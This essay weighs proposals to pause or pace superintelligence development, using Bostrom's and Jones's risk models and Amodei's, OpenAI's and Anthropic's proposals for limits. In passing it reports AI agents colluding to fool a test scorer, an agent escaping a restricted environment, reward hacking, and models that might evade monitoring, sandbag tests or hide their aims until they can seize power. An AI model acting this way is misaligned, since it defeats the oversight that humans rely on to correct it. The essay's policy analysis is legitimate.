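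Politicians, at least, can respond to a warning that doesn't mention malice. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The widely quoted parts of his post concern reckless companies and systems that could "hack anything", not machines that hate people. Fortune (2026) reports that within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development, so some of the pressure for limits predated the post.

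Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the warning and called for slower progress. Gardels (2026), in the Noema essay *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, argues that such candour makes people more anxious, though a company might hope it would reassure them. Gardels welcomes a pause, but says the question now is whether anyone can develop and enforce safeguards good enough to stop AI from escaping human control altogether. Gardels also cites the advice of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, to unplug the computers once AI agents communicate in ways that humans can't understand.

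Such admissions plausibly make people more anxious, because when a company says its safety work needs time to catch up, people may wonder why it hasn't stopped already. But most Americans in the YouGov poll were worried about losing control of AI almost a year before Amodei's essay, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI companies also fear a public that "despises data centers". Only polls from before and after the admission could separate its effect from these other sources of hostility. Even if anxiety rose, that would not be a reason for companies to keep quiet about a real danger.

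It also doesn't matter much whether the companies had selfish reasons for speaking up, because a self-interested warning can still be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that AI bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may also kill us all.

The choice of words could matter more. Gardels writes that OpenAI's agents "colluded" and "conspired" to break out and hack a website. They did work together, but mainly to fool a test's scorer. Readers who picture a conspiracy against humanity may want AI shut down, while those who picture agents cheating on a badly designed test may want better tests and stronger barriers. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same account of a fatal incident, varying only whether the AI wanted to kill people, didn't care, or made a mistake. They could then ask each group which limits on AI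 it would support.

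## Whether fear should slow the research, and by how much

A given catastrophe kills the same number of people whether the AI that caused it hates them, doesn't care about them or has made a mistake. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI research therefore has to count the total risk of catastrophe, not only the risk from malice. Motive still matters because it affects how bad the outcome would be, whether people could bargain with the AI, and how much they would gain from more research time.

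A given chance that a superintelligence will be malicious deserves more weight than an equal chance that it will be indifferent. A malicious superintelligence might keep people alive so that it could go on hurting them, which could be worse than extinction, while an indifferent one with no use for people would have no reason to make them suffer.

Malice would also make bargaining harder. If an AI were about to destroy a town by mistake, the townspeople would only need to warn it. If it were indifferent to them and would gain 10 units by clearing the town for solar panels, they could offer it something worth 11 units to build elsewhere. If it were malicious and also valued their misery at 100 units, they would have to offer more than 110, and it could demand still more by threatening other towns. Its threats would be believable because it would want to carry them out anyway.

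More research time helps most against error, because ordinary testing reveals many errors. It helps against indifference or malice only if researchers can find out what goals an AI has, which is difficult when the AI detects the test. In cases of misuse, more time can help either defenders or attackers, depending on who uses it better. A hospital could spend an extra year fixing its software while a criminal spends that year looking for new flaws.

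### Bostrom's surgical patient

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive now.

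In his simplest model, people live for another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on how effective the medicine is. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

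But nobody has to choose between now and never. During a delay, safety research might reduce the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. For a risk that starts at 50%, his formula gives these results:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
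|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting only leads to more deaths, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays are best when progress falls between these extremes. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years.

Bostrom then allows the pace of safety research to vary. He expects the fastest progress in the weeks and months after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work, and slower progress once they have solved the easier problems. In this version, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

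In another version, researchers keep testing the system and launch it sooner if it does well. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. That is reasonable if the danger comes from mistakes, which would also show up in tests. But a system that behaved well until it could seize power would pass every test, so the researchers would launch it as early as a safe one.

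Bostrom points out that the best time to launch differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor gain most from an early launch, because they can't wait as long or have less to lose. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent". He worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65. That worry isn't irrational, because someone who cares most about the next seven years has little reason to risk them for a chance at the next 1,400.

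The most disputed assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is its narrow focus on existing people. A critic in the online discussion thought it obvious that society shouldn't decide on this basis. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. That describes how governments behave but doesn't justify it. Bostrom himself says in the comments that he wouldn't argue that focusing on existing people is the correct moral view.

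### What a year's delay has to achieve

A simplified calculation shows how the trade-off works. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose success would lengthen every life so much that the years before it hardly matter, and that launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. Someone alive now then has an 80% chance of a very long life. If the launch comes a year later, they have a 99.25% chance of living to see it, so waiting is better for them when

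0.9925 × (1 − new risk) > 0.80

A year's delay benefits people now alive if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, to about 19.4% or lower.

The reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 90%, the lowest that MIRI's leaders expect without government action, a reduction of less than 0.08 percentage points is enough, because people who die during the delay lose only a small chance of a long life. If the risk is 1%, the year's work would have to remove three quarters of it.

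At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a one-year delay would have to cut a 20% risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. He gets that rate by assuming that people are equally likely to die at every age. But most people die old, and half the world's population is younger than about 30, so far fewer than 2.5% will die in the next year. His model therefore overstates the loss of life during a short delay by a factor of about three. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, starting from 20%, the best delay under his formula would be about eight months. With the actual death rate, waiting would remain worthwhile for several years.

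The illustration assumes that death is the worst that can happen. If a malicious AI could make the outcome as bad as a very long life is good, a cut of about 0.23 points would be enough. The illustration also leaves out future generations, who would favour a longer delay if it made them more likely to exist. It leaves out any war or pandemic that a superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime, which would count against delay. Finally, it doesn't account for whether researchers would make progress on safety during the year. If they learned nothing, 62 million people would lose their chance of a longer life and everyone else would face the same danger.

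### Jones's trade between wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If running advanced AI for another year would raise everyone's consumption by 10% but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should run it. If the chance of extinction is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should switch it off at once.

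Even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year, people should eventually stop using the AI, because as they get richer they have more to lose and gain less from extra money. If each doubling of consumption is equally welcome, which economists call log utility, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would then be 55 times as rich, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If extra money loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%.

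Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, so his results are no guide to how long anyone should run a real AI. But they show that a small difference in the assumed risk can change the best choice from 40 years of rapid growth to an immediate shutdown.

In his second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the technology. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, people whose enjoyment of extra money falls off quickly should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because money can buy only so much enjoyment. But if AI raised growth to 10% and also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29%. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for taking a large risk depends much more on AI making people live longer than on its making them rich.

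Jones leaves out safety research, and accepts that it may be best to wait until such research has reduced the risk. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, since only the first could end humanity. An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should take even bigger gambles. That is worrying if a handful of executives make the decision, because much of what they would risk belongs to other people.

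### Whether a probability of doom means anything

All of these calculations need a figure for the risk, and Deutsch doesn't think there is a meaningful one. In the dialogue Walker hosted, he said that asking for someone's probability of AI doom is a trap. If they answer zero or one, they are claiming that no evidence could change their mind. If they answer anything else, even one in a million, their opponent can reply that this is far too high a risk of human extinction and that we must do whatever is needed to prevent it. Deutsch objects that the number describes only what is in a person's brain, while the real event depends on a vast number of unknown forces. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of machine.

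Pinker thinks it is reasonable to put a number on one's confidence, though perhaps not when we know so little that we are picking numbers at random. He pointed to prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a resignation, and to Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters who assign probabilities, and adjust them as news comes in, regularly do better than newspaper pundits. Deutsch replied that successful bettors make money from knowledge, not feelings. He also doubted that betting makes people think more clearly, since it doesn't seem to have that effect on gamblers.

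Deutsch's trap works only if the loss is infinite. In the illustration above, eliminating a one-in-a-million risk would justify a delay of only about 70 minutes. If the calculation also counted a trillion future people, each as important as a person alive today, it would justify about six days. With a quadrillion, it would justify sixteen years. The answer would then depend on a guess about how many people will ever live, and Deutsch is right to distrust that kind of argument.

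His objection to the risk figures themselves is harder to answer. Tetlock's forecasters make many predictions and soon learn which were right, but nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction. Forecasters can still show how accurate they are on related questions, such as whether a new model will break out of its test environment within a year. Those forecasts would be useful evidence about the larger risk, though they couldn't settle it.

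A government that lets a company launch a superintelligence is acting as if the risk is low enough, even if it refuses to put a number on that risk. Deutsch's advice to argue about how the machine works is good, because a probability is only as reliable as the explanation behind it. But two people who agree about how the machine works may still need to tell each other whether they think disaster is a remote possibility or the most likely result.

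### Proposals for a halt

None of the main proposals to limit AI depends on the idea that machines will hate us. MIRI's, the most drastic, is based on the idea that they will be indifferent to us. As Bostrom describes it, the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom thinks Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help the world build it safely.

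If the risk is as high as MIRI believes, such a long delay is easy to defend even from the selfish point of view of people alive today, provided it makes success much more likely. The same fear motivates the ban on algorithm research. If researchers kept finding ways to train powerful models on less hardware, inspectors would eventually have to look for dangerous projects in ordinary office buildings instead of huge data centres. But policing what researchers work out on paper would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

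The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less specific. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for going ahead. Its supporters fear human extinction, but also the loss of freedom and control, so the statement rests partly on the fear that AI would be indifferent to people and partly on the fear that people would misuse it. Someone who doesn't think catastrophe is likely, and puts the risk at 5%, could still sign it because they consider 5% too high or because they think a few companies have no right to decide for everyone.

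The statement's two conditions could be very hard to meet. Scientists might never agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built one, and if Bostrom is right, much of the best safety research can't be done until the real system exists. A ban that covered only superintelligence would still let researchers study highly capable models. But they would need to know where superintelligence begins, which is hard to judge because today's models are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

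### Amodei's slower pace

In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

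Two developments have changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. One is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could make models improve faster than people can learn to control them. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He thinks another year or two of research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

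His proposal rests mainly on the danger of AI that is indifferent to harm, though he also mentions misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. His argument depends only on the agents' willingness to do harm in order to succeed, although calling them a "fanatically devoted collective" may suggest malice.

Bostrom's model supports Amodei's view that time is more useful once there are capable systems to study. But time is also useful for making regulation, which the 2023 letter asked for too, and legislatures can start writing laws before a dangerous model exists. If countries had begun negotiating in 2023, they might have had inspectors by the time they needed them. Waiting until the danger is plain makes the research more useful but leaves less time to agree on rules.

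Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments, since some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

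*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace the most advanced models more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed people could do so safely.

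He also rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats the risk as a fixed property of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that careful work can make the risk very small. Anthropic's strategy depends on that claim. The company says it sets an example by building AI responsibly at the front of the field, but working there also speeds up the race, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and if he is right, a race to match those standards doesn't justify speeding up AI development.

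### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. In 2025 it planned to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI later changed this goal to having AI do a significant part of its research alongside people. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary.

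On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

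*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A kind superintelligence might run the world well and still leave people unable to change its decisions. This reason for a limit doesn't depend on malice, indifference, error or misuse, so even someone who disagreed with MIRI about everything else could accept it. The safeguards that OpenAI wants before each step would also help against indifference, since the first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

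OpenAI suggests measuring how close a model is to a limit by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they help its competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than counting computing power, because laboratories keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

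Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic four days later. He published the company's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks. One is that the score comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses whatever the model learns later from rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored almost the same on prediction, but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable overall, scoring 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first.

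Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the prediction score got worse but the model didn't. His most serious objection is that a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to put more effort into reward-based training, which he thinks is more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained in environments it could cheat, shows how badly this can go. The limit could therefore increase the indifference that makes AI dangerous.

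Kaplan would keep the prediction score but also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly. A model that is brilliant at chemistry but can't deceive its supervisors worries people for different reasons from one that can deceive them. But a model clever enough to evade monitoring might deliberately do badly on tests of that ability. The prediction score has the advantage that developers measure it before a model has learned to be an agent.

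Neither company has said exactly what should happen when a model reaches a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause put it at a real disadvantage. It argues that shared rules are necessary so that careful companies don't fall behind. That is also a good reason for penalties, since a company that breaks a voluntary limit gains an advantage over those that obey it.

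### What a delay could cost

The most powerful argument against delay is that it postpones cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The years of clinical trials that new drugs need don't weaken this argument, because if a discovery comes a year later, so do the trials and the cure, and people die in that year whom the cure would have saved. A better reply is that much useful medicine may not need superintelligence. A limit on the most powerful models would leave laboratories free to use existing ones on cancer or dementia.

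The importance of staying ahead of rival states depends on which danger people have in mind. If an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone, it makes no difference which country builds it, but if the main danger is misuse, it matters a great deal whether a dictatorship builds it first. Amodei worries about both, so he wants to slow down without losing the lead. He would restrict exports of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But export controls could make China less willing to cooperate, particularly if China thinks safety is an excuse for holding it back.

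Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, find nothing useful to do, and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Governments might exempt military research, and so push AI towards weapons and secrecy. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast when it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require the kind of central control that Sutton fears. Bostrom finds one option relatively attractive among the pauses he considers, which is for a leading company to use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, which is why he favours it, but also why it is likely to be short.

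A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold. Even rational leaders may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and their successors may feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single body controlled the decision. The risk of such delay is a weakness of a strict international ban, though MIRI could reply that a later generation can end an overlong pause but nobody can undo extinction. Fixed expiry dates would help because governments would have to justify each extension.

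### Who would set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting the companies decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. He accepts that evaluators working inside a company could be useful, but in banking the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without such requirements and penalties, he expects them to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron. He also expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn to eventually apply for engineering jobs at the company.

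Amodei's November essay partly answers this. It calls for laws as well as promises, and Mowshowitz quotes it as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the rules. But Karpf's point about salaries still stands and applies to government inspectors too. A law that only gave evaluators a desk would be worse than one that required companies to pay into a fund, which an independent body would use to hire evaluators at competitive wages.

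His objection matters most if the danger is indifference or error, because competing companies are tempted to overlook both. A company has its own reasons to stop a model from insulting customers or announcing that it hates people, but much less reason to spend an extra six months looking for a hidden fault that may not exist.

The US government has so far relied more on agreements than on binding law. Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China's government has said since 2023 that AI should always remain under human control, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither government's position supports a halt. A hotline would help with accidents, since both governments would want to know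 quickly that an escaped system was not a deliberate attack. It would help much less if one of the two governments misused AI.
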